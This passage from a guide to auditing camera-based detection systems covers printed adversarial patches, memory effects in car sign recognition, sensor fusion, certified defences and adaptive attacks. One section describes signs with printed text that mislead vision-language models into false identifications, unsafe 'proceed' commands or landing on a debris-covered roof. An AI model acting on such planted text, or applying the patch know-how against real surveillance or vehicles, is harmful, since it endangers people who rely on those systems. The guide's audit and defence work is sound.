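| The adversarial sheet | 13 | |

The optimised pattern got 13 people past the alarm and the best control got 4 past, so about 9 of the 36 seem to depend on the optimisation. If the blank sheet had got 11 people past, the problem would mostly be how the detector handles partly covered bodies. The operator could then add a camera at another angle or train the detector on pictures of people carrying boards.

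A failure still counts against the system when the controls explain its cause. The yard's claim covers any printed sheet, so the system has also failed if an intruder reaches the fence behind a blank one without setting off the alarm. In that example, all 13 approaches that raised no alarm count as failures.

Comparison with an ordinary photograph matters most for naturalistic patches, which attackers design to look like everyday images. If an unaltered photograph of a dog has the same effect as an optimised one, the optimisation has contributed nothing. *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) studies naturalistic patches on physical signs, with a detector trained on a custom dataset.

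A blank sheet also has to be some colour. The digital tests of AdvAD included three plain controls, and the table gives the average mAP of three detectors with each kind of patch pasted onto the objects:

| Patch | COCO photographs | PASCAL VOC photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 56.27% | 45.25% |
| Plain grey | 54.24% | 44.39% |
| Plain white | 50.48% | 38.97% |
| AdvPatch, an existing attack | 32.09% | 24.49% |
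| AdvAD | 28.32% | 22.72% |

The white patch lowered mAP more than the grey patch on both sets of photographs, by about 4 and 5 points. A tester who had used only the grey control would have overestimated the pattern's effect. AdvAD's pattern lowered mAP by 22 points more than the white patch on COCO and 16 points more on PASCAL VOC. The comparison has no result for photographs without a patch, so the effect of covering the objects is unknown.

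### Safety, permission and disclosure

The auditor needs written permission from whoever owns the site, the camera and any object the testers alter. Tests with traffic signs or vehicles should take place on a closed track, because a patched stop sign on a public road could mislead vehicles that aren't part of the test and cause a crash. A decorated test car can also raise legal questions. In the Czech Republic, owners have ten days to register a change in a car's colour, according to Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, and nothing may cover the number plate or make it harder to read.

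At the freight yard, the guards must know when tests take place, or they may confront a tester as an intruder. They also shouldn't ignore alarms during the two-week audit, so someone has to watch the fence in person. The cameras will record the testers and perhaps passers-by, so the plan should specify who may see the video and when the auditor will delete it.

Anyone with the image file of a working pattern can copy and print it, so the auditor should keep the file secret, count the printed sheets and destroy them after the test. The operator should get the full results first. If a pattern made using public weights works, other systems built from those weights may share the weakness, so the publisher of the weights and the software supplier should hear about it too. The parties should agree in advance when the auditor may publish and what happens if a supplier doesn't answer, as happened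 to Trail of Bits with YOLOv7. A public report can describe the test conditions and success rates without including the pattern.

### Physical evidence in the 2026 patch studies

Researchers have tested printed attacks on detectors for years, including the stop-sign experiments of 2018 and the person patch of 2019. Newer papers report much larger digital tests, but their physical tests are often still small.

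The TriPatch study tested printed patches of 24 by 24 cm at three distances (0.5, 1 and 1.5 m) and three angles (−30, 0 and 30 degrees), with 20 runs per combination, or 180 in all. The paper reports high success rates, which were best at 1 to 1.5 m and somewhat lower from the side. It shows the rates only in a chart, without the counts behind them. The only physical comparison is with people who wore no patch, so readers can't tell how often a blank sheet would have had the same effect.

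The distances limit the result further. The paper describes 1.5 m as far range for surveillance, but most security cameras watch people from much further away. A sheet would have to be 1.6 m wide to look as large at 10 m as the patch did at 1.5 m. At 0.5 m, many cameras would show only part of the body. The study is reasonable evidence that a printed patch can defeat a detector at arm's length or a little beyond, but it provides almost no evidence about the freight yard.

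TriPatch's digital results aren't comparable with ordinary mAP because the researchers treated the detector's own output on clean pictures as correct, which sets the mAP without a patch at 100%. The paper's text and its table of transfer results also appear to be inconsistent about which detectors are surrogates and which are victims. For the pair YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN on the INRIA photographs, the two values are 1.15% and 44.25%, so a patch built on YOLOv2 either nearly disables Faster R-CNN or leaves it with almost half its detections. An auditor choosing a surrogate would need to know which reading is correct.

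The researchers tested AdvAD physically in two stages. They first printed whole pictures that already contained the patch and photographed the prints, which tests only the losses from the printer and camera. They then placed printed patches in outdoor and indoor scenes with vehicles and people. This order is worth copying because if a pattern works in the first stage but fails in the second, the cause is probably distance, angle or light. The paper claims consistently high success in the real world, but it illustrates both stages with example pictures and gives no counts, so auditors have no success rate to use.

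AdvAD's evidence for transfer comes from digital tests, mainly on SSD, the only one of the three detectors not used to optimise the patch. On COCO photographs, SSD reached an mAP of 32.08% with the AdvAD patch and 52.07% with a plain white one. This is good evidence that the patch works on at least one detector it was not optimised against, but it is still unknown whether it works equally well after printing.

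### noRecognition

Security professional Bill Swearingen's noRecognition project, which drew wide press attention in August 2026, uses AI to generate patterns for clothing and vehicles that are meant to stop camera software from recognising people, faces and cars. Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, puts the number of patterns at 31 million and describes the results as promising, but reports significant gaps between simulation and real-world use.

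The figure appears to count tests rather than patterns. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) reports 31.7 million digital tests, and the project has eleven target models. Testing each pattern once on every model would mean about 2.9 million patterns. Swearingen told the magazine that he had beaten every model he tested but was still looking for one pattern that works on many at once.

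Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* reports that the project's scores come from simulated printing and filming, with full access to the models' weights. The project's best result against a detector extracted from a deployed camera was 148 misses in 240 tests (61.7%). Against YOLOv5, the miss rate reached 90%. These white-box results belong with the digital tests, even though the simulation imitates cloth and a lens.

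The design includes some good precautions. According to hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), each pattern's score is the difference between its result and that of a solid black garment covering the same area. The project also tests the patterns on people who did not appear during optimisation and reports the result from the worst camera angle. But 148 out of 240 is a raw count, so it includes any cases in which a black garment would also have hidden the person. hamradio.my gives no measured result for the black garment on that detector.

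There is much less evidence from real cameras. In June, *No Recognition* (Wilmore, 2026) described the clothing patterns as under development. The team ran the first public test on 7 August at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, covering a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a pattern and driving it past a vehicle-identifying camera made by Flock. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said afterwards, as quoted by TechSpot.

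Assodigitale writes that the car triggered no alert, while Centrum.cz writes that the system did not detect a vehicle at all. These are different results, because a detector can find a car without the system sending an alert. According to Centrum.cz, the public evidence is one test on one camera, with no independent audit, raw logs or complete video.

To show that the pattern caused the result, the team would need to publish logs of repeated passes by the same car with the pattern, without it, and in a plain wrap. The demonstration also can't confirm the 61.7% figure, which is for people in patterned clothes and a different detector. An auditor should record a car hidden once from one camera only as a reason to investigate further.

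The freight-yard operator might want to know whether a store-bought garment could defeat the camera. Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) argues against trusting such products without serious testing. An operator would also need to test them before concluding that they don't work. If the scope covered clothing, the auditor could buy one and include it in the preliminary runs. But public examples may understate the threat, because the clothing project keeps its strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators can't train their models on them.

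### Light, infrared and depth cameras

Instead of printing a patch, an attacker can project a pattern onto a wall, a sign or a person, then switch it off a second later and leave no trace. Projection works best in the dark, since sunlight is too bright for most projectors. The tester should record the brightness of the surroundings along with the projector's power and distance. There are two controls: the same scene without the projector, and the same scene under plain light as bright as the projection. The second is needed because glare alone may blind the camera.

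People can't see infrared light, but many security cameras use it at night, so a lamp that looks dark to a guard may appear as a bright spot in the picture. Zimmer's slides for the NDSS security symposium include both an infrared torch and printed film as ways of altering a classifier's input. The work follows much the same order as a patch test, from modelling the change and choosing an optimiser to digital experiments and then real-world validation. The freight-yard claim covers only printed sheets in daylight, so the scope should list infrared light among the exclusions.

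Robots and vehicles may have stereo cameras. The software finds the same point in the left and right pictures and calculates its distance from how far it has shifted between them. Nearer objects shift more. With lenses 12 cm apart and a focal length of 700 pixels, the distance in metres is 84 divided by the shift in pixels, so an object 6 m away shifts by 14 pixels.

A repeated pattern can make a stereo camera's software match the wrong points between its two images. On a board 6 m away with identical stripes every 6 cm, the stripes appear 7 pixels apart. If the software matches a stripe with its neighbour, it measures a shift of 7 or 21 pixels instead of 14 and places the board 12 m or 4 m away. The vehicle may then brake too late or for no reason, even if the detector's box is correct. Fences and tiled walls can cause the same error without an attacker. Testers can place a striped board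 at several distances measured with a tape, compare them with the camera's readings, and repeat the test with a board whose pattern doesn't repeat.

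## From a missed detection to a failure of the whole system

A detector can miss a person in most frames of a video without harm if the alarm needs only one correct detection. But a single wrong frame can do lasting damage if later software stores the error and acts on it. The share of frames that an attack spoils can therefore overstate or understate how often the product fails.

### Printed attacks on four commercial cars

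Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested printed hiding attacks on four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They list five models, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, but don't reveal which four they tested. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack.

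The team rebuilt three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) because none had public code. They computed each one on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and used the results as transfer attacks. This gave six patterns for each type of sign and 30 combinations across the five functions. On sunny afternoons they set up the signs on the empty roof of a car park and drove towards them at 5 mph from about 50 m away, three times per combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the driver a stop sign before reaching it or a speed-limit sign on passing it. All four cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

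Two combinations succeeded in all three runs and the other 28 never did. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between models.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the car that recognised both types. An auditor shouldn't apply the 6.67% to any particular car, because it averages over cars and patterns, and an attacker can choose both. With the right pattern, the vulnerable car missed the stop sign in all three runs, though that is a small sample. The original papers would also have been a poor guide to which pattern to print, because FTE had the best record in them, including a success against an unnamed commercial car, but fooled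 none of these four cars.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They counted every car sold by five brands, one of which they didn't test, and assumed that all of a brand's models behave alike, so the real share is probably smaller.

### Cars that remember signs

While investigating the low success rate, the team found that some cars store the signs they detect. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present in every run, even when it had been shown for one second and hidden for 60. The fourth car did not store the sign. The other three may store signs for longer than 60 seconds, which was the longest interval tested.

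Wang and colleagues call this design spatial memorization. The car keeps a detected sign in memory until it has passed the sign's position, whereas ordinary object tracking typically drops a vanished object within about three seconds. A hiding attack has to work along the whole approach, because one second of clear detection can be enough to store the sign. An appearing attack becomes easier, because one brief false detection stays in memory until the car has driven past.

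Memory can't explain all the failed attacks. The car without it resisted all six stop-sign patterns, probably because the patterns didn't transfer to its model. The only car that missed a sign does have memory. Wang and colleagues describe memory only as a potential major factor.

The low speed may also have helped the cars. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m, and at 35 mph it takes about three. The cars on the roof had seven times as long to detect each sign at least once, so a pattern that failed there might succeed on a road.

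### From per-frame rates to system-level success

Researchers usually average an attack's success over all the frames of a car's approach. Wang and colleagues show how this average can be misleading with an example in which the attack always fails in the first half of the approach and always works in the second, for an average success of 50%. If the car remembers the signs it detects, a hiding attack with this record never succeeds, because the car stores the real sign in the first half. An appearing attack with the same record always succeeds, because the car stores the false sign in the second half.

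Their metrics extend this reasoning to any approach. Let d be the distance from which the detector normally finds the sign, v the car's speed and t the shortest time the car needs to store a sign. The approach then contains m = d / (v × t) stretches, each long enough to store a sign once. If the testers have measured the attack's success rates f₁ to fₙ in n equal segments of the approach, the system-level rates for hiding (SysHA) and appearing (SysAA) are

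SysHA = f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) × (1 − f₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(m/n).

If the rate f is the same everywhere, these expressions simplify to f^m and 1 − (1 − f)^m. Suppose the detector finds a sign from 30 m, and the car drives at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and needs half a second to store the sign. Then m is about 4.5. A hiding pattern that works in 80% of frames succeeds on 37% of approaches, and an appearing pattern that works in only 20% of frames succeeds on 63%.

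The team printed the three hiding attacks again, measured them outdoors with full access to the target models, and applied the metric:

| Hiding attack | Average per-frame success | System-level success (SysHA) |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

When the attacks were transferred to six other models, their success rate averaged 39.1% per frame but only 12.6% at system level. SIB's appearing version had lower per-frame rates than its hiding version but higher system-level rates, at 87.6% with full access and 64.2% by transfer. Refining appearing attacks may not be worth the effort, since one extra design feature raised RP2's per-frame success by 22% on average but its system-level rate only from 98.2% to 100%.

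These system-level figures depend heavily on t, and the shortest display in the memory test was one second. In the example above, the 80% hiding pattern succeeds on 61% of approaches if t is one second and on practically none if t is 0.05 seconds. The team averaged over this range and over three speeds. The formulas also treat the stretches as independent, although a pattern that works in one frame will often work in the next because neighbouring frames look alike. Real hiding rates may therefore be higher than SysHA. The metric is useful for deciding which patterns to test on a real car, but an auditor shouldn't report it as the car's failure rate.

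### Ten distance bands at the freight yard

The invented freight yard's alarm works similarly, since a detection in any one of ten distance bands sets it off. Suppose a sheet hides an intruder in each band 90% of the time. If the bands are independent, the intruder gets through all ten undetected on 0.9^10, or about 35%, of approaches. If the bands always fail together, the intruder gets through on 90% of approaches.

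Real approaches probably lie in between. Suppose the sheet hides the person in 99% of bands when the sun is low and in 81% when it is high, and half the approaches happen in each light. The sheet still hides the person in 90% of bands on average, but 90% of approaches are silent in low sun and 12% in high sun, or 51% overall.

The auditor can check for this by recording the result in every band and comparing the share of silent approaches with the product of the ten band rates. If the product is 35% but the testers observe 60%, something is making the bands fail together. The first things to check would be the light and the carrier's clothing. The yard's acceptance criterion is based on whole approaches, so the verdict doesn't depend on whether the bands are independent. A report that gave only the band rates could worry the operator needlessly, because if the bands were independent, a sheet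 that hid the person in 79% of band crossings would get past the alarm on fewer than 10% of approaches.

For false alarms the calculation runs the other way. Imagine posters that make the detector report a nonexistent person in each band 10% of the time. Every scan of the ten bands then has a 65% chance of setting off the alarm. The operator may respond by requiring detections in two neighbouring bands. With independent bands, that changes both risks:

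| Alarm rule | Silent approaches with the sheet | False alarms per scan with the posters |
|---|---|---|
| A detection in any band | 35% | 65% |
| Detections in two neighbouring bands | 92% | 8% |

The new rule stops most of the false alarms but lets through nearly every intruder carrying the sheet. Some false alarms also remain, because the posters hang there all night while the intruder makes only one approach. If each scan has an 8% chance of a false alarm, ten independent scans have a 57% chance of producing at least one.

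### Tracking and braking

Two settings of a tracker, the software that links detections from frame to frame, determine how much a missed detection matters. The hit count is the number of frames in which a new object must appear before the tracker accepts it. The reserved age is the number of frames the tracker keeps an object after it vanishes. For video at 30 frames per second, *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* uses a recommended hit count of 6 frames (0.2 seconds) and a recommended reserved age of 60 frames (2 seconds).

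With these settings, a hiding attack has to succeed in 60 frames in a row to erase an object. If the frames were independent, an attack that works in 98% of frames would succeed in every frame of a given run of 60 only about 30% of the time. The hit count also filters out objects that an appearing attack produces for only a frame or two. A car that stores a sign after one brief detection lacks this protection.

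An attacker can also exploit the same tracker by shifting a box instead of removing it. In digital tests on 20 clips of recorded driving, shifting the box for three frames diverted the track in nearly every case, while attacks aimed only at the detector succeeded at most 25% of the time. The false track can last two seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 27 m. The real object stays missing until the tracker has counted six new detections.

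For a vehicle, the timing of the misses matters as much as their number. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed five stop signs with adversarial patterns, filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m and measured how often four detectors found them at each distance. They fed these detection rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, a route planner and brakes. The most effective pattern had a per-frame success rate of 71.2%, but the simulated car ran no stop signs at 25, 30 or 35 mph, in ten runs per setting.

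The tracker was always tracking the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance. At 30 mph, that distance was about 15 m, and with one of the patterns, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m.

The 71.2% also includes misses the pattern didn't cause. The detector in that test, YOLOv2, never found even an unaltered sign beyond 20 m. Averaged over the paper's nine distance ranges, it missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time, so the pattern added less than five percentage points. Testing an unaltered sign at every distance as a control shows how many misses would have happened without the pattern.

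Wang and colleagues then designed attacks around the car's braking distance and how large the sign appears to the camera during a real approach. The violation rate rose by around 70%, which presumably means percentage points, since the earlier patterns had caused no violations. An auditor who tried only the earlier patterns would have passed a system that the newer attacks defeat. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, a 2026 paper, cites the earlier finding of no violations as a reason for closed-loop tests on real hardware, in which the vehicle's movements change what the camera records next.

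### A second sensor

Radar doesn't respond to printed colours, so combining it with a camera might protect a vehicle from patches. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five programs that combine the two sensors on recorded drives. It simulated eight kinds of camera interference, including blur and an extra lens in front of the camera, and three kinds of radar interference, altering only one sensor at a time.

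Moderate camera interference caused severe errors in object detection and distance estimates, even though the radar data were intact. Radar interference did less harm, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the programs' strong dependence on the detailed camera images. They didn't test printed patches, so the study can't show how often a patch would defeat such a system, but it does show that adding a radar isn't enough to prevent these errors. Radar can also be attacked. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, lists a radar attack that uses metal-foil objects.

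How the software combines the sensors can matter more than how good they are. Suppose the freight-yard operator adds a thermal sensor that misses 10% of intruders, while the sheet hides 35% of intruders from the camera, and the two sensors' misses are independent. If either sensor can trigger the alarm, 3.5% of intruders trigger no alarm. If both sensors must agree, that rises to 41.5%, which is worse than the camera alone. An operator might still choose the second rule because it reduces false alarms.

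The two sensors' misses are probably not independent here either, since a sheet of card also blocks some of the body heat behind it. The auditor should therefore stage approaches with both sensors running rather than multiply their separate miss rates.

### Control rules and human operators

Ordinary software can also override the output of a model that an attack has fooled. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) placed patches on roads in the CARLA simulator and had three complete driving programs steer a car past them. The attacker knew the weights of each vision model but not the rest of the program.

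Patches designed to stop the car worked against all three programs. Patches designed to steer it out of its lane fooled the vision models, but the cars stayed on course. Two of the programs, TCP and NEAT, compare the planned path with GPS targets and override it if it deviates too far. With this check switched off in TCP, the patch pushed the car out of its lane. NEAT's car stayed in its lane even without the check, probably because of the controller that turns a planned path into steering commands.

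The GPS rules gave no protection against an unwanted stop, which can cause a crash on a fast road. They also rely on a signal that an attacker may be able to fake, as the SkyScan red team did. The evidence is limited to two locations in one simulated town and to programs that, as far as the researchers know, no real vehicle uses. The part of the method useful to an auditor is switching off one safeguard at a time to see which one stopped the attack and what would happen if it failed.

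In the tests on commercial cars, the driver was the remaining safeguard. The vulnerable car didn't display the stop sign, but a driver looking at the road could still see it. The tests didn't measure how often drivers would also have missed the sign. The consequences would be worse if the driver relied on the display or if the car braked for stop signs by itself.

The freight-yard claim covers events only up to the alarm, but a guard must then decide whether to respond. If the sheet gets 4% of intruders past the alarm and guards dismiss 20% of genuine alarms because they have seen too many false ones, about 23% of intruders meet no response. The auditor can estimate the dismissal rate by mixing recorded alarms from the staged approaches with everyday ones and asking guards which they would act on. This also avoids sending testers to the fence unannounced.

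### Printed text and vision-language models

Some newer robots and drones pass camera images to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a command to stop or proceed. An attacker may be able to change that command with a readable sign, even if every object in the scene remains easy to detect.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding such signs. A language model proposes short phrases, tests them on the target model and uses the failures to improve its proposals. A second search then looks for the phrase and colours that work best across many pictures of a scene. The attacker needs only the target model's outputs and the instructions its operator gave it.

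One test used a drone program that searches for a particular car. A detector first finds all the cars, and a vision-language model then picks the one that matches a description, in this test a Santa Cruz police patrol car. The researchers put the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car. On pictures they hadn't used to design the attack, the attack succeeded 91% of the time with GPT-4o and 66.5% with InternVL2.5. Without the words, the rates were 0% and 15%. The detector had correctly found the cars, so a test of the detector alone would have recorded no error.

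They also printed signs for a small robot car that had another robot in its way and should have stopped. The table shows how often the model gave the command to proceed:

| Model | No sign | Sign on a vehicle | Sign at the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one case, GPT-4o's output mentioned the other robot and the risk of a collision but still gave the command to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe, so better detection wouldn't have helped.

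The researchers calculated the robot-car rates from individual photographs, so these are also single-frame results and don't show how many complete drives would have ended in a collision. They did test complete landings with a simulated drone. Without a sign, the drone always chose the clear roof. When the debris-covered roof had a "Safe to land" sign, the drone landed on that roof in 92% of runs.

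The comparison photographs of the robot car had no sign, so it's unclear what a blank sign or unrelated text would have done. Other trials suggest that the wording matters a great deal. On the drone-landing task with GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 6.3% of the time with a poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours, 25.5% with well-chosen phrases in plain colours, and 72.75% with the full method. Both models date from 2024, and an auditor would have to repeat the test on whichever model the product uses.

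The freight yard could have the same weakness if the operator added a vision-language model to review each alarm picture and cancel false alarms. If an intruder carried a sheet that reads "Authorised maintenance", the detector might find the person in all ten bands and the reviewing model could still cancel the alarm. The yard's claim covers any printed sheet, so the auditor would have to test sheets with text, starting with obvious phrases, and save the reviewing model's output along with the detector's scores.

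## Testing a detector that has defences

Suppose the freight-yard operator responds to the failed approaches by adding a defence, meaning extra training or software that helps the detector withstand patches. The auditor built the original sheets against the undefended detector. If they stop working, that shows only that the defence stops those sheets, and an intruder who knows about the defence can design a new sheet to get past it. To test the defence fairly, the auditor has to know how it works and design attacks against it.

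### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while training it. For each batch of pictures, the program searches for an alteration that raises the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. In symbols, the developer looks for the weights w that minimise

E[max L(w, x + δ)],

where x is a picture, L is the loss and the maximum is over every alteration δ within a set budget. The inner search is usually a short version of the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack that a tester would run.

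The finished detector runs as fast as before because only its weights have changed. Training takes longer, and the detector usually loses a little accuracy on ordinary pictures.

A model trained this way resists the alterations used in training, and perhaps similar ones. Many developers train against faint changes of about 4/255 to every pixel value, which prepares a model poorly for an attack printed on a sheet. Training on patches alone can fail too. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried it on a Faster R-CNN in *PBCAT* and measured an AP of 35.4% against a patch attack, slightly below the undefended model's 37.3%.

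### Finding and masking patches

Other defences alter whatever looks like a patch before the image reaches the detector. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) smooths regions where neighbouring pixels change abruptly. Jedi finds regions with high entropy, whose pixel values are unusually hard to predict, and paints over them. SAC uses a separate network to outline the patch, completes the outline and removes what is inside. Feature Norm Clipping (FNC) works inside the detector and caps the abnormally strong features that patches tend to produce.

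An operator can add most of these defences to an existing product without retraining the detector, but they take extra processing time and sometimes cover harmless parts of the image. With no attack present, Li and colleagues found that Jedi lowered AP on the INRIA pedestrian photographs from 96.2% to 92.3%, while SAC left it unchanged. But when Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, rendered people in clothes with harmless random patterns, SAC cut the detector's AP on them from 88.52% to 48.46%.

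These defences don't cover attacks that lack the feature they search for. LGS may miss a smooth pattern, and a defence that searches for patches may miss clothing patterned from collar to ankle.

### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can cause a stated failure. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) gives such a proof for hiding attacks that use a single patch. The software divides the picture in two along each of 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, one line at a time. For each line, it blanks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then swaps the sides and repeats. Including one run on the unaltered picture, that makes 121 runs.

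If an intruder holds a sheet at chest height, one of the horizontal lines probably passes just below it. When everything above that line is blank, only the legs remain, and the detector may recognise a person from them. The attacker can't influence this detection because none of the sheet's pixels are left.

The software then has to merge duplicate boxes, and the attacker can exploit this step too. A box found in the unmasked picture, which the attacker can manipulate, may replace the box around the legs. ObjectSeeker allows this only if the other box has the same label and covers more than 60% of the legs box. Suppose the person fills 1,000 pixels and the legs box covers 500 of them. Any replacement must then cover more than 300 pixels of the person, so a "person" box always remains on at least 30% of the body.

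For a certified object, the main results guarantee that the output will include a correctly labelled box overlapping the object, whatever an attacker prints on one square patch covering 1% of the picture. The overlap may be tiny, and the box may be far too large. That is enough for the freight-yard alarm, which only has to detect a person somewhere in a band, but not for a car that estimates distance from the size of a box. The guarantee also does not cover false boxes.

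It applies only to the objects that pass the certification check. With the detector YOLOR, the shares were:

| Position of the patch | PASCAL VOC objects certified | COCO objects certified |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 41.5% |
| Close to it | 46.7% | 28.8% |
| Over it | 18.0% | 15.5% |

Someone carrying a sheet belongs in the bottom row. The size limit suits the yard reasonably well, because a 1% patch in a 640 by 360 pixel picture is 48 pixels wide, and the 40 cm sheet looks smaller than that when it is more than about 4.6 m from the camera. The proof doesn't cover uncertified objects, but they aren't necessarily vulnerable.

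Certification needs the true bounding box and the assumed patch size, so an auditor can run it on labelled test pictures but not on live video. The proof also assumes that nothing outside the patch changes, but a real patch casts a shadow on the person behind it.

Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly, with AP dropping from 94.3% to 92.9% on PASCAL VOC and from 70.3% to 69.3% on COCO. The defence did need a lot of extra computing, and Xiang and colleagues used eight graphics processors and other optimisations to get the time per picture down to 40 milliseconds on PASCAL VOC. They also tried two patches of 0.5% each and certified 5.1% of objects against patches placed over them. They checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions, on 200 pictures, so this result is an estimate rather than a proof.

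Some certified defences guarantee only a warning. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) distinguishes, for classifiers, between certified recovery of the correct label and certified detection of an attack, and notes that detection methods often need a fallback. DetectorGuard, an earlier defence for object detectors, issues warnings but doesn't guarantee the correct label. With YOLOR, it raised false alerts on 5.2% of clean PASCAL VOC images. At one image a second, that would be about 187 false alerts an hour.

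Some guarantees also cover faint changes to the whole picture. *LipSSD* (2026) describes median smoothing, which covers both box positions and labels as long as the total change stays under a limit, but is hard to use where the detector must respond quickly. Formal verification, which analyses the network's calculations directly, can't yet handle large detectors. The YOLO test in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses a much reduced network and pictures of 52 by 52 pixels, whereas a 640 by 360 picture has 85 times as many pixels.

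### Building an adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is one redesigned with full knowledge of the defence it faces. Suppose the yard's operator installs a masker that gives every region of the picture a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and paints any region above 0.5 grey. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Write down what the defence relies on. This one works only if adversarial patterns score above 0.5 and ordinary people score below it.
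2. Put that into the attack's loss. The tester can extend the objective for printed patches and minimise E[S(D(x, t(p))) + c × M(x, t(p))]. As before, S is the highest "person" score for picture x with the altered sheet t(p). D is the masking step and M is the suspicion score of the sheet.
3. Approximate any part without usable gradients. The switch at 0.5 has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the tester replaces it with a smooth curve that paints a region 12% grey at a score of 0.4 and 88% grey at 0.6.
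4. Attack the defended system as a whole. The approximations serve only for the search. The tester judges each finished pattern with the real masker, the real detector and the yard's own threshold.

The tester should try several values of the weight c. If c is too high, the search finds a sheet that doesn't trigger the masker but no longer fools the detector. The tester should also include c = 0, because a sheet that makes the masker paint the whole person grey hides an intruder just as well. A penalty for triggering the masker steers the search away from such sheets.

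The earlier sheets belong in the comparison. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use an old pattern, so if the adaptive sheets do worse than the old ones, something is wrong with the adaptive attack. The usual checks for gradient masking also apply.

The tester also has to decide what the assumed intruder knows about the defence. The yard's outsider could easily download an open-source masker and attach it to the public weights, so the tester should build some of the sheets using that combination.

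### Clothes that beat an adversarially trained detector

Zhang and colleagues used printed clothes to test nine defences on a Faster R-CNN, including adversarial training against faint pixel changes of 4/255. They optimised a pattern on a 3D model of a person, printed it on cloth and had a shirt and trousers made from it. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. The attack succeeded in a frame if no "person" box with a confidence above 0.5 matched the wearer.

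The undefended detector missed people wearing clothes designed to fool it in 96.09% of frames, while the adversarially trained detector missed them in only 5.47%. An auditor who stopped there would have judged the defence effective. The researchers then optimised a new pattern against the adversarially trained detector, which missed the wearer in 76.56% of frames. The percentages are consistent with a total of 128 frames, in which case this detector would have missed the wearer in 7 frames with the old clothes and 98 with the new ones.

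The physical results include no clothes with a random pattern, but the first set serves as a rough control for this detector. It was also a shirt and trousers in a busy print, so the print and cut alone can hardly explain the 76.56%.

A third outfit, optimised on three versions of the detector together, defeated all nine defences, with success rates from 64.84% to 98.44%. For every outfit, the success rates against SAC and another defence, NAPGuard, were exactly the same as with no defence, so these two had probably failed to detect the clothes.

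Larger patches can also defeat a defence. In digital tests of FNC, Zhang and colleagues began with patches whose sides were a fifth of the diagonal of the person's box. For someone 1.75 m tall and 0.5 m wide, that is 36 cm, close to the size of the freight-yard sheet. At that size, FNC kept AP above 53%, compared with 37.3% for the undefended detector. When the patches were 50% wider, about 55 cm, FNC lost this advantage under adaptive attacks. Patches made for the undefended detector left FNC's AP above 60% at every size, so a tester who used only those would have missed the weakness.

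### PBCAT

Several of the same researchers changed the training in response to the weakness to clothing. PBCAT, by Li and colleagues, combines strong local changes with faint ones over the whole picture. During training, the program places a square patch at a random position on an object and divides it into 64 smaller squares. It alters the 32 with the largest gradient by up to 64/255, since changes there are likely to do the most damage. It also changes every pixel value in the picture by up to 4/255. About half the objects get no patch, which helps to preserve ordinary accuracy.

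Li and colleagues compared this training with other defences on a Faster R-CNN, using adaptive attacks throughout. The table shows some of their results. The patch tests used INRIA photographs, and the clothing test used rendered people.

| Defence | AP without attack, INRIA | AP against a patch | AP against patterned clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% |
| LGS | 95.9% | 24.1% | 3.9% |
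| SAC | 96.2% | 57.1% | 0.3% |
| Jedi | 92.3% | 64.4% | 2.3% |
| FNC | 96.8% | 53.0% | 6.0% |
| Training on faint changes | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% |

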